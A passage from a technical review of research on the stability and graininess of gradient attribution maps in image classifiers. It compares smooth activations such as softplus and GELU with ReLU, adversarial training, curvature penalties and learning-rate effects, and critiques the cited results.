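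The combination also made other attribution methods more stable. At 2.5 per cent noise, the correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.76 for gradient times input, from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients, from 0.78 to 0.94 for guided backpropagation and from 0.91 to 0.98 for layer-wise relevance propagation. Guided backpropagation on the ordinary ReLU network was already more stable than the plain gradient on the robust network. Its high correlation is not a reason to prefer it, because the outlines it produces remain when a network's weights are randomised.

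These results are good evidence that training with softplus makes gradient maps more stable under small random noise. The experiments did not test adversarial perturbations or compare maps across training runs. They also did not include SmoothGrad, so they don't show whether one pass through a softplus network gives a more stable map than SmoothGrad's many passes through a ReLU network.

### Grain as a measure

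Mehrpanah and colleagues do compare softplus networks with SmoothGrad, but they measure the grain of the maps. They calculate expected frequency in five steps:

1. Compute the attribution map and replace each score by its rank among the scores, so that the size of the gradient has no effect.
2. Use a Fourier transform to split the map into waves, from broad ones that vary slowly across the image to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel.
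3. Square the strength of each wave and average over all directions, which gives a power S(ω) for each frequency ω.
4. Rescale the powers so that they add up to 1.
5. Average the frequencies, weighting each by its power.

As a formula,

EF = ∫ ω · S(ω) dω

EF is low for a map with a few broad patches and high for one that looks like television static. Because the scores are ranked, tiny differences decide the order where many scores are close to zero, so grain in the unimportant parts of the map can raise EF. Mehrpanah and colleagues note this sensitivity and average over 1,000 images to reduce it.

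Expected frequency describes a single map, so it does not measure stability, which depends on how much the map changes when the input changes slightly. A linear model whose weights look like static has a very grainy but perfectly stable map. Conversely, a network could produce one smooth blob that moves from the left of the image to the right after a tiny input change. Its expected frequency would be low before and after, but its map would be highly unstable.

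Smoothing the activation may well improve both properties, since a sharply bending function can cause both grain and jumps. The CIFAR-10 correlations and the EF results are consistent with this, but they come from different networks. Measuring both properties on the same networks would show how closely the two are related.

### Why a sharp activation should give a grainy map

To connect the activation with the grain, Mehrpanah and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel. This is a function k(x, y) that measures how strongly a training step on input y changes the network's output at input x. For extremely wide networks, the trained function is approximately a weighted sum of kernels, one for each training image x_i:

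f(x) = Σ α_i · k(x, x_i)

The network's gradient is then a weighted sum of the gradients of the kernels, so a sharp kernel produces sharp changes in the gradient.

The kernel of a ReLU network has a sharp peak where the two inputs coincide, because the share of units active for both inputs falls linearly as the second input moves away from the first in any direction. With random weights, this share is 1/2 − θ/(2π), where θ is the angle between the inputs. Blurring ReLU with a Gaussian has the same effect on the kernel as adding independent noise to each unit's sum z. With this noise, even identical inputs don't activate exactly the same units, so the peak is rounded.

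When a function is written as a sum of waves, a sharp peak requires much stronger high-frequency waves than a rounded one. Taking a derivative multiplies each wave's amplitude by its frequency, so the gradient emphasises the high frequencies further.

The last step moves from pixel values to positions in the image. Along a given row, the brightness curves of the image being explained and a training image cross somewhere. Near the crossing, the difference between them changes roughly in proportion to position, so moving along the row traces out the peak of the kernel. If the peak is sharp, the derivative switches abruptly between neighbouring pixels and the map looks grainy, whereas a rounded peak makes the derivative change gradually.

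Several steps of this argument are weak. The kernel describes networks of infinite width, and the proof reduces the training set to a single image. It also assumes that brightness varies smoothly across the image, which, as Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge, excludes edges. The proof about blurred activations also mistakenly adds the Gaussian's precision, instead of its variance, to the variance of z. As written, this would reverse the conclusion, but the corrected proof supports it.

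A more serious weakness is that the proof applies the kernel separately at each position. If a kernel depends on the distance r between two whole images, x and t, its derivative with respect to pixel i is

k′(r) · (x_i − t_i) / r

At a crossing, x_i − t_i passes through zero gradually, so the derivative does not switch abruptly even if the kernel has a sharp peak at r = 0. One might therefore expect less grain, but the argument does not establish this for real image networks.

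Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that predictions from the kernel may be inaccurate and need to be tested by experiment. Their measurements support the step from activation to kernel, since the strength of the kernel's components fell off most slowly for ReLU. The step from kernel to map depends on the trained networks.

### Ten training runs on three datasets

For the main experiment, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks with softplus at several values of β. The training datasets were Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet that they used at two image sizes. They used the full ImageNet only to test pretrained networks. They ran each setting with ten random seeds, and on average EF rose with β on every dataset. They attribute the variation between individual runs to the random starting weights.

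Repeating the training makes the trend much more reliable than a single run per setting. But it does not test whether attributions are stable under retraining, because ten networks could have nearly the same EF and still highlight different pixels.

The networks were also far from fully trained. ReLU networks learn faster than softplus networks, so Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped each run once it reached a fixed validation accuracy of 80 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, 70 per cent on CIFAR-10 or 60 per cent on Imagenette. This makes the comparison fairer, because differences in EF can't then come from differences in accuracy. But a classifier that gets four in ten Imagenette pictures wrong is too inaccurate to deploy, and the CIFAR-10 networks of Dombrowski and colleagues reached about 85 per cent.

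Stopping early could also favour softplus, because training can offset a small β by increasing the weights, and a short run leaves less time for this. Mehrpanah and colleagues therefore trained networks on Imagenette without stopping early, for about 200 epochs. Sharper activations still tended to give grainier maps, but the trend was less clear than before. The networks now differed in accuracy too, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining difference in graininess came from the activation.

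The CIFAR-10 experiments with noisy images partly fill this gap. Those networks were trained to a normal accuracy for their size, and their correlations still rose steadily as β fell. So longer training does not necessarily remove the benefit, at least for stability in a small network.

### Batch normalisation, skip connections and depth

Most networks in use are more complex than plain convolutional networks, so Mehrpanah and colleagues also tested skip connections (which carry a layer's input past the layer) and batch normalisation in slightly deeper networks on Imagenette. Skip connections increased the grain slightly, and batch normalisation generally increased it considerably. With every combination of the two, softplus at β = 1 gave a lower EF than ReLU. In their summary, Mehrpanah and colleagues name ReLU as the largest contributor to the grain.

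Balduzzi and colleagues found that skip connections with batch normalisation reduce the shattering of gradients, which seems to conflict with this result. But they compared gradients across different inputs in networks with random weights, while the EF experiments measured variation across a single map in trained networks. Batch normalisation could therefore reduce shattering across inputs and still increase variation within a map.

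The result means that the activation is not the only design choice that affects a network's attribution maps. Many common image networks, including ResNet, use batch normalisation, and their softplus versions may have grainier maps than the plain networks in the main experiment.

Changing the depth from four to seven layers barely changed how fast the high frequencies fell off. The kernel theory predicts this, but the range is too narrow to support strong conclusions about networks with 50 or 100 layers. The pattern also held for Imagenette images from 46 by 46 to 224 by 224 pixels. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images had a negligible effect, so it was no substitute for a smooth activation in these tests.

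### One pass compared with SmoothGrad

The most direct comparison with SmoothGrad uses two convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, one with ReLU and one with softplus at β = 0.9. Mehrpanah and colleagues computed several kinds of attribution map for both, and the table shows EF and the explanation gap, ΔEF, for each network. Grad-CAM, in the last row, weights the feature maps of an inner layer by their gradients.

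| Attribution method | EF, ReLU | ΔEF, ReLU | EF, softplus | ΔEF, softplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

SmoothGrad reduced the EF of the ReLU network's map by 27 per cent. Replacing ReLU with softplus reduced the EF of the plain gradient by 48 per cent, with one backward pass per map. Applying SmoothGrad to the softplus network reduced EF almost no further. If these figures hold generally, one pass through a smooth network gives a less grainy map than many passes through a ReLU network.

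The results from the ten training runs suggest a smaller effect than a reduction by half. For Imagenette at 224 by 224 pixels, the plot includes both β = 0.8 and values close to ReLU, but its scale runs only from 3.25 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.25 × 10⁻⁴, so average EF falls by at most about a quarter. The plot for the smaller Imagenette images covers an even narrower range in relative terms.

With a reduction of about a quarter, the plain gradient of the softplus network would be roughly as grainy as SmoothGrad's map of the ReLU network. That would be a useful saving in computation but not a clear improvement in the map. The comparison also depends on SmoothGrad's noise level, since more noise would normally remove more grain from its map.

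The gap itself needs care. Mehrpanah and colleagues first define it as the squared difference between the gradients of the original network and the surrogate, added up over the data:

G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

where f̃ is the surrogate. They then replace it with ΔEF, because most attribution methods do not provide their surrogate explicitly. G compares the maps feature by feature, while ΔEF compares one summary number from each map.

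EF stays the same when a map is shifted or rotated. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it is a drawback for judging faithfulness. If an error moved every score 50 pixels to the right, wrapping around at the edge, the map would point to the wrong part of the image, but ΔEF would be zero.

In the table, for example, Integrated Gradients has a gap of only 0.007 on the ReLU network, although its map can differ a great deal from the plain gradient at x. The gap of 0.000 for guided backpropagation on the softplus network may have a simpler cause. The method changes the backward pass at ReLU units, and a softplus network has none, so software that applies the rule only at ReLU layers would return the plain gradient.

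The zeros in the first row are true by definition because they compare the plain gradient with itself, so they would appear even for a network that was badly trained or relied on the image's background. The softplus network gives a less grainy map that is also the exact gradient of the function making the predictions. This does not establish that the map is more stable than SmoothGrad's. One could test that by adding the same noise to the same images and comparing the correlations for a softplus network's plain gradient with those for SmoothGrad on an equally accurate ReLU network.

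## Whether the effect holds in transformers and other current architectures

Softplus made gradient maps steadier and less grainy in small convolutional networks. Few deployed networks use softplus, but most transformers use GELU or SiLU, which are also smooth. If a smooth activation were enough to stabilize gradients, the plain gradients of these transformers should already be stable, and explaining the models should not require SmoothGrad.

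### ReLU against GELU in one transformer

Mehrpanah and colleagues compared ReLU and GELU in a Vision Transformer by training a version of ViT-B16 with each activation from scratch on Imagenette. A Vision Transformer cuts an image into square patches, 16 by 16 pixels in ViT-B16, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Attention layers then mix information between tokens, and small fully connected networks, which contain the activation function, process each token separately.

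The plain gradient had an expected frequency (EF, the measure of grain) of 0.239 with ReLU and 0.248 with GELU. The paper's theory predicts a lower EF with GELU. The difference is only about 4 per cent, whereas softplus nearly halved EF in the convolutional network.

The comparison has only one EF value per activation. In the convolutional experiments, EF varied between runs that differed only in their random seed, so chance could explain a 4 per cent difference. Imagenette also has fewer than 10,000 training images, which is very few for a transformer with about 86 million weights.

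The table with these results contains errors. Guided backpropagation's EF differs from the plain gradient's by 0.014 in the ReLU network and 0.001 in the GELU network, but the table lists explanation gaps of 0.000 and 0.014. The gaps for Grad-CAM are also swapped between the two networks, and its EF of 1.197 for the GELU network seems to have a stray 1 in front. The preprint has a similar error in its ImageNet table, which lists 1.133 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50. Mehrpanah and colleagues give 0.133 in the conference version, and this value matches the listed gap.

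One pair of columns in the transformer table therefore looks swapped. If the gap columns are swapped, GELU still has the higher EF, which conflicts with the theory. If the EF columns are swapped, GELU has the lower EF and the conflict disappears. The guided backpropagation results suggest that the EF columns are correct, because guided backpropagation should barely change the map of a network without ReLU units. In either case, changing the activation changed EF by only about 4 per cent.

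Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that the transformer architecture affects EF more than the activation does. Even with ReLU, the transformer had an EF of 0.239, much closer to the 0.202 of the softplus convolutional network than to the 0.390 of the ReLU convolutional network. They suggest that a transformer corresponds to a different kernel from the sharply peaked one in their theory.

The patches offer a simpler possible reason. For the pixels of one patch, the gradient is

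∇f = Eᵀ g

where E is the matrix that turns pixels into a token, and g is the derivative of the class score with respect to that token. E is the same for every patch and every image, and the activation affects only g. The fine pattern inside a patch is therefore always a mixture of the same learned filters. When a ReLU unit switches off, the scores change across whole patches at once. In a convolutional network, units switch separately at each position, which can create sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.

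The SmoothGrad results fit this explanation, since averaging over noisy inputs changes g but not E. SmoothGrad left the EF of both transformers unchanged to three decimals, although it had lowered the ReLU convolutional network's EF by 27 per cent. Too little noise could also explain the lack of change in the transformers. If the patches are the reason for it, EF is a poor guide to stability in transformers, because a ReLU unit that switches can make the scores jump without making the map grainier.

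### GELU is not a blurred ReLU

The theory of Mehrpanah and colleagues concerns ReLU convolved with a Gaussian, which is the average output of a ReLU unit whose sum z carries Gaussian noise ε of size σ:

E[ReLU(z + ε)] = z · Φ(z/σ) + σ · n(z/σ)

GELU is z · Φ(z), so it lacks the second term even when σ = 1. It is the average output when noise affects only whether the unit is on, and an active unit still outputs the noise-free z. In the blurred ReLU, the noise is also added to the output. Noise that turns a unit on tends to be positive, and the second term is the average amount the noise adds.

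The missing term changes the slope, and so the gradient:

| z | Slope of ReLU | Slope of blurred ReLU, σ = 1 | Slope of GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.09 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 1.09 |

At z = 0, GELU's second derivative is exactly twice that of the blurred ReLU, and SiLU's is exactly twice that of softplus with β = 1.

The softplus with β = 0.9 in the convolutional test bends less than a third as sharply at zero as GELU does, so GELU should help less. This does not explain why GELU would give a grainier map than ReLU, because GELU is still smoother than ReLU.

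Transformers also have sources of curvature that a change of activation leaves in place. Suppose an attention layer chooses between two tokens with values v₁ and v₂. Its output is

v₂ + s(u) · (v₁ − v₂), with u = q · (k₁ − k₂)/√d

where s is the logistic function, q is the query (what the current token is looking for), k₁ and k₂ are the keys against which the layer compares it, and d is their length. The layer moves smoothly from one token to the other as u passes through zero. But if training makes the query and key weights three times as large, u becomes nine times as large, and the same transition happens over a much smaller change in the input. With large enough weights, attention behaves almost like a switch.

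Layer normalisation divides each token's values by their standard deviation. Halving that standard deviation doubles the layer's first derivatives and quadruples its second derivatives. The Hessian bound for fully connected softplus networks includes neither normalisation nor attention. Both transformers in the comparison had normalisation and attention layers, which may help explain why the activation made so little difference, but not why GELU came out higher.

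### Comparing ready-made networks

On ImageNet, Mehrpanah and colleagues measured an EF of 0.263 for a pretrained ResNet-50, which uses ReLU, and 0.222 for a pretrained ViT-B16, which uses GELU. The smooth activation may not explain the transformer's lower EF, because ResNet-50 also has batch normalisation, which generally increased grain considerably in their convolutional networks, and the transformer has none. In the Imagenette comparison, where the architecture stayed the same, the advantage of GELU disappeared.

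EF does not measure stability, but Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) measured it on networks with all three activations in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. They made 50 noisy copies of each of 100 ImageNet images, changing every input value by up to 0.1, and recorded the largest change in the attribution map, called max-sensitivity. They also report relative input stability, which divides the percentage change in the map by the percentage change in the input. Lower is better for both. Integrated Gradients used 200 steps, and SmoothGrad used 50 samples with 10 per cent noise.

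| Network | Activation | Max-sensitivity, Integrated Gradients | Max-sensitivity, SmoothGrad | Relative, Integrated Gradients | Relative, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | ReLU | 0.69 | 0.139 | 30.3 | 102.3 |
| MobileNetV4 | ReLU, with smooth attention blocks | 0.90 | 0.113 | 23.1 | 24.1 |
| ViT-Base | GELU | 0.47 | 0.045 | 20.6 | 12.5 |
| DeiT3 | GELU | 0.64 | 0.038 | 42.1 | 40.3 |
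| EfficientNet | SiLU | 0.35 | 0.046 | 18.8 | 17.0 |
| EVA-02 | SiLU | 0.66 | 0.044 | 134.2 | 16.8 |

By max-sensitivity, the four networks with smooth activations had more stable attribution maps than the two with ReLU, especially with SmoothGrad. But max-sensitivity depends on the size of the attribution scores, which differs between networks. On the relative measure, which corrects for this, the ReLU networks fell in the middle of the range for Integrated Gradients. For SmoothGrad, ResNet101 was still the least stable, but MobileNetV4, the other ReLU network, was more stable than DeiT3, which has smooth activations.

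The results on a second dataset, photographs of cat and dog breeds, favour smooth activations more clearly. By the relative measure, Integrated Gradients scored 23.8 on ResNet-50 and 16.5 on MobileNetV2, which uses a capped ReLU. On three networks with GELU, it scored 11.7 (ConvNeXt-B), 10.2 (ViT-B) and 6.4 (DINOv2-S). With SmoothGrad, the two groups overlapped again, as the ReLU networks scored 21.5 and 11.5 and the GELU networks scored between 11.2 and 13.7.

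These figures are consistent with a benefit from smooth activations, but the networks also differ in depth, normalisation, training data and training recipe, any of which may affect stability. Weight decay alone, for example, could stabilise a ReLU network's attribution maps about as much as softplus did in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Dombrowski and colleagues.

The test inputs also differed between the two models in the ImageNet experiment. Comparing the local Lipschitz estimates reported by Myana and colleagues with max-sensitivity implies that the input changes were about 22 units long for ResNet101 and 45 for EVA-02, which is consistent with image widths of 224 and 448 pixels. Both methods in the table also average over many gradients, so the results do not show how stable the plain gradient is, which single-pass attributions depend on.

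### A method that works with either activation

Myana and colleagues collected these figures to test their own attribution method. It follows the same straight line from baseline to input as Integrated Gradients and divides the change in output at each step among the features. Feature i receives the share

w_i = exp(g_i²/τ) / Σ_j exp(g_j²/τ)

where g_i is its derivative at that step and τ is a temperature, which they usually set to 3. A high temperature makes the shares nearly equal, while a low one gives almost everything to the features with the largest derivatives. The formula gives the most even shares that still favour sensitive features to a chosen degree, hence "entropy-regularised".

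The method lowered max-sensitivity by a factor of about 1,600 to 16,000 compared with Integrated Gradients. The factors for ResNet101 and MobileNetV4 were about 8,000 and 9,000, well within the range for the smooth networks. Myana and colleagues conclude that the gains do not depend on the activation function, and they report the same for adversarial perturbations. Because this finding concerns the improvement from their method, the networks could still differ in how stable their maps were without it.

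Much of the improvement comes from smaller scores. By the relative measure, the improvement factor was only between 4 and 84. A high temperature also makes the map more stable but less informative, because it pushes the scores of all features towards the same value. Myana and colleagues chose τ = 3 because it kept measured faithfulness and object localisation close to their best values. The pixel ranking may still be less stable than the scores suggest, since the formula preserves the order of the squared derivatives at every step. Measuring the top-k overlap between the maps of clean and noisy images would test this.

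The theory behind the method does depend on the activation, because it assumes that the gradient changes at a limited rate. This assumption holds for the smooth networks but fails at the kinks of ReLU. For ReLU networks, Myana and colleagues apply their theorem to the blurred version of the network that underlies SmoothGrad. Less blur keeps this version closer to the original network but weakens the guarantee.

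The method computes 200 gradients per map, so it also cannot replace a single pass. Each step takes about 25 per cent longer than a step of Integrated Gradients.

### Stability depends on the attribution method too

In the ImageNet results, whether EVA-02 or ResNet101 was more stable depended on the attribution method. EVA-02 was less stable with Integrated Gradients (134.2 against 30.3 for ResNet101 by the relative measure) but more stable with SmoothGrad (16.8 against 102.3).

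Elangovan and Ting argue that explanation stability in general depends on the explanation method. They compare it to statistical significance, which is meaningless unless the test is named. In their chest X-ray experiment, the network with the most stable explanations under LayerCAM was different from the one under Grad-CAM++. They compared the maps after 8 and 19 epochs of training, counting a point as highlighted if it scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

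Switching from LayerCAM to Grad-CAM++ reduced the overlap of the highlighted regions from 0.777 to 0.643 for InceptionV3 and from 0.519 to 0.383 for ResNet50V2, but only from 0.699 to 0.690 for DenseNet201. The choice of method mattered most for COVID-19 images, where InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. All three networks classified the X-rays almost equally well.

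The overlap measure exaggerates the stability of maps that mark large areas. Two random regions that each cover 80 per cent of an image have an expected overlap of about 0.67, so part of the difference between the networks may reflect how broad their maps were.

All three networks use ReLU in their standard form, but their overlaps ranged from 0.383 to 0.777, so architecture and attribution method can make a large difference even when the activation stays the same. Elangovan and Ting hypothesize that DenseNet201 was consistent because each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.

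They also answer the objection that one well-chosen method is enough. In their view, there is no accepted rule for matching methods to networks, so a developer could report whichever method makes a network look stable. They partly accept another objection, that different methods measure different things and should be expected to disagree, but they see this as a further reason to name the method in any claim about stability.

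The plain gradient is a specific attribution method, and in a smooth network its sensitivity to input changes is given by the Hessian, which depends only on the network and the input. The argument therefore does not rule out that smooth activations affect the stability of plain gradients, but any such effect need not extend to Grad-CAM or LayerCAM, which use gradients at an inner layer.

Isolating the effect in transformers would require changing only the activation and measuring stability directly. Dombrowski and colleagues did this for ReLU and softplus in a small convolutional network. Singla and colleagues compared GELU and SiLU in ResNet-18, but they measured the input Hessian rather than stability, and only after adversarial training. The two Imagenette transformers of Mehrpanah and colleagues differ only in their activation. Correlating their gradient maps before and after adding noise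 to the test images would show whether GELU makes the plain gradient more stable, provided that the two networks are equally accurate and the result holds over several training runs.

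## Other training methods that make gradients stable

Softplus lowers one factor in the curvature bound, the activation's largest second derivative. Training can also reduce the other factors, the weights and slopes, as weight decay did in Dombrowski and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments.

### A curvature penalty for ReLU networks

A penalty on the Hessian of the class score does nothing for a ReLU network, so Wang and colleagues penalise the curvature of the training loss instead. The loss is curved even where the class scores are linear, because the softmax function, which turns the scores z_k into probabilities p_k, is curved. They approximate the Hessian of the loss by

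H̃ = J · (diag(p) − ppᵀ) · Jᵀ

where the columns of J are the input gradients of the class scores. Training then minimises the usual loss plus a multiple of the largest eigenvalue of H̃. With two classes, that eigenvalue is

p(1 − p) · ‖∇z₁ − ∇z₂‖²

Training can lower the penalty by shrinking the gradients or by making the prediction more confident. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the penalty has little effect on images that the network already classifies confidently. In the curvature bound, the penalty acts on the weights and slopes. It doesn't remove the kinks, though smaller gradients also mean smaller jumps at the kinks.

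Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with this penalty and attacked the maps of 500 images. By nearly all measures, the maps were much more stable than after ordinary training, whether they came from the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad. One measure, cosine distance, ignores the length of the gradient, so smaller gradients alone do not explain the gain. The penalty did about as well as adversarial training, which trains on deliberately perturbed images, and sometimes better. Another method, which penalises changes in Integrated Gradients, gave the most stable maps, but training took longer and accuracy fell more.

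*Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced ATEX, another early method, which trains a network to resist manipulation of its explanations. ATEX constrains only the network's predictions, so it affects the curvature indirectly and avoids the second derivatives that a Hessian penalty needs. It improved on a baseline softplus network, which suggests that softplus alone leaves some instability that training can remove.

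### Adversarial training

For each training image, adversarial training searches for the small perturbation δ that raises the loss most, and then trains the network on the perturbed image:

minimise the average of max loss(x + δ), with no input value changed by more than ε

For small ε, the worst perturbation raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the loss's absolute derivatives. Adversarial training therefore penalises large gradients, and this penalty again affects the weights and slopes in the curvature bound.

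Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, using 1,000 test images per dataset that all the networks classified correctly. When they added noise to the images, the attribution maps of the adversarially trained networks changed less, as measured by SSIM. These maps were also sparser by the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of the total. Adversarial training raised the index for the plain gradient from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10. On Imagenette, where the training perturbations were much smaller, the index rose only from 0.51 to 0.53.

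Alongside these gains, accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 89.9 to 79.9 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, from 90.9 to 80.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3 to 70.8 per cent on Imagenette.

Bhusal and colleagues also found that a map could change while the predicted class stayed the same and the class scores barely moved. They measured this by relative output stability (ROS), the largest value of

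‖(a(x) − a(y)) / a(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(y)‖

over nearby inputs y with the same predicted class. The division by a(x) is feature by feature, z is the list of class scores, and a small minimum keeps the denominator above zero. Lower is better, and adversarial training made ROS worse in all six comparisons.

This result is consistent with the better stability under noise. Adversarial training makes the class scores more stable, which shrinks the denominator of ROS. If the map changes half as much as before but the class scores change only a third as much, ROS rises by half even though the map is more stable. Sparse maps can also have a higher ROS because they contain many values near zero, and dividing by these turns tiny changes into large relative changes.

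### Smoothing the feature maps

To improve ROS, Bhusal and colleagues added a smoothing block after the first convolutional or residual block and kept the adversarial training. If A is the set of feature maps at that point, the block outputs

A + C(blur(A))

where the blur averages each value with its neighbours in a 3 by 3 window, and C is a learned mixture of the channels. The block is linear, so it acts through the weights and leaves the activation's curvature unchanged. It also passes on the original A, so it mainly strengthens coarse patterns relative to fine ones and does not filter out the fine ones.

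The table gives ROS for the three kinds of training.

| Dataset and attribution method | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, plain gradient | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| Imagenette, plain gradient | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
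| Imagenette, Integrated Gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Adding smoothing to adversarial training improved ROS in every row, but ROS stayed worse than after ordinary training. For the plain gradient, smoothing reversed about two thirds of the worsening caused by adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST and almost none of it on CIFAR-10. It kept most of the sparsity and further improved SSIM under noise, most clearly on Imagenette. However, it reduced accuracy on Imagenette by another 4.2 percentage points, to 66.6 per cent.

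Chance may account for some of the differences in ROS. Bhusal and colleagues also tried a mean filter, which is nearly the same as their Gaussian filter because, at the width they chose, the corners of the Gaussian window have at least 95 per cent of the weight of the centre. Yet for Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, ROS was 9.19 without a filter, 8.56 with the Gaussian filter and 10.18 with the mean filter. The difference between the two filters was larger than the improvement from the Gaussian filter. Repeated training runs would show how much ROS varies by chance.

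The faithfulness test removed the highest-scoring pixels, filled the gaps from neighbouring pixels and measured the loss of accuracy. Adding smoothing to adversarial training raised the plain gradient's score on all three datasets, with the largest gain on Imagenette, from 0.13 to 0.19. The score for Integrated Gradients fell from 0.31 to 0.28 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.40 to 0.38 on Imagenette, and stayed at 0.49 on CIFAR-10.

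In a user study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated plain gradient maps for 20 images on a scale from 1 to 5. They did not know which network had produced each map.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Makes the participant trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
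| Chosen as easiest to understand, side by side | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Most of the gain in trust came from adversarial training, and smoothing added only 0.06 points. Participants found the ordinary maps noisy and the adversarial ones sharp but incomplete. These ratings show which maps people find clear, but they don't measure faithfulness.

### The learning rate

The learning rate, the size of each training step, can also affect stability. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that a large learning rate makes gradient maps more stable without an added penalty or extra computation.

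If the loss has curvature h in some direction of weight space, a step with learning rate η near a minimum multiplies the distance to the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηh. When h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training cannot settle there. A large learning rate therefore leads training to flatter minima. For the ResNet-50 in the experiments, the limit 2/η is 400 at the low learning rate of 0.005 and 4 at the high rate of 0.5.

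Flatness in the weights also limits the input gradient, because the first layer multiplies its weights W₁ by the input x. For an output f,

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖∇_{W₁}f‖

If a network's output changes little when W₁ changes, it therefore also changes little when x changes, unless W₁ is large. The full argument covers all layers and assumes that a similar ratio does not worsen as the learning rate rises. Mehrpanah and colleagues checked this assumption on a small three-layer network.

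Their theory concerns the same softmax part of the Hessian that Wang and colleagues penalise. It leaves out the curvature of the class scores, which depends on the activation's second derivative. A large learning rate and a smooth activation therefore act on different terms of the curvature bound and could complement each other.

### Smooth activations against the alternatives

Mehrpanah and colleagues compared these methods on Imagenette by attacking the gradient maps of 500 images. Their sensitivity score is essentially the largest distance the attack could produce between the original and new maps, after scaling both to length 1. It runs from 0 to about 2, and lower is better. The smooth activation was softplus with β = 1 in ResNet-50 and GELU in the Vision Transformer ViT-B/16. All the other networks in the table used ReLU.

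| Method | Sensitivity, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Sensitivity, ViT-B/16 | Accuracy, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, low learning rate | 0.61 | 77% | 0.11 | 67% |
| Smooth activation from the start | 0.10 | 75% | 0.07 | 63% |
| Smooth activation put in after training | 0.00 | 10% | 0.06 | 59% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 0.11 | 84% | 0.08 | 74% |
| Adversarial training | 0.21 | 78% | 0.08 | 68% |
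| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.30 | 79% | 0.10 | 66% |
| High learning rate | 0.10 | 83% | 0.07 | 73% |

Sharpness-aware minimisation trains the network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. The transformer needed a lower learning rate in its output layer than in the rest of the network, because using the same high rate throughout made training unstable.

Training with softplus made the ResNet's maps as stable as a high learning rate did, but accuracy was eight percentage points lower. The gradient penalty gave similar stability and the highest accuracy, but training took about four times as long as with the high learning rate.

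Putting softplus into the trained ResNet reduced its accuracy to 10 per cent, which is chance level for ten classes. Its gradients were almost perfectly stable, but they are useless for explaining the original network. β-smoothing always risks this kind of drift from the original network, and here it happened at the same β that worked well for VGG-16 in the experiments of Dombrowski and colleagues.

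The transformer results allow a direct comparison of GELU and ReLU, which the measurements of grain did not. GELU lowered sensitivity from 0.11 to 0.07 under attack and from 0.05 to 0.01 under random perturbations, but the GELU network was less accurate. The benefit did not extend to smaller transformers. Under attack, the ReLU and GELU versions both scored 0.69 on STL-10, another image dataset, and 0.29 and 0.28 respectively on CIFAR-10.

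Softplus did better in the smaller ResNets. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it lowered sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.08, compared with 0.18 for adversarial training and 0.24 for a high learning rate. The gradient penalty raised sensitivity to 0.57. No method was best everywhere, and softplus with β = 7 made ResNet-50's maps less stable, which Mehrpanah and colleagues do not explain.

The baseline is weak because its learning rate is low. Raising the rate improved both accuracy and stability, so a developer who tunes it for accuracy may already have much of the benefit. Softplus would then have less room to improve stability than the fall from 0.61 to 0.10 suggests.

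The attack, on the other hand, may underestimate the instability of the ReLU networks, because it uses second derivatives to find perturbations that change the map. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain the logarithm of the class probability, which has nonzero second derivatives even in a ReLU network, so they do not switch to softplus for the search. However, these derivatives come from the softmax and contain no information about nearby kinks. With only two classes, the map's direction would be constant within each linear region, and the attack would have no gradient to follow to change it. In a softplus network, the attack can also use the activation's curvature. The advantage of softplus over the ReLU methods could therefore be larger than the table indicates.

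### Activations inside attention

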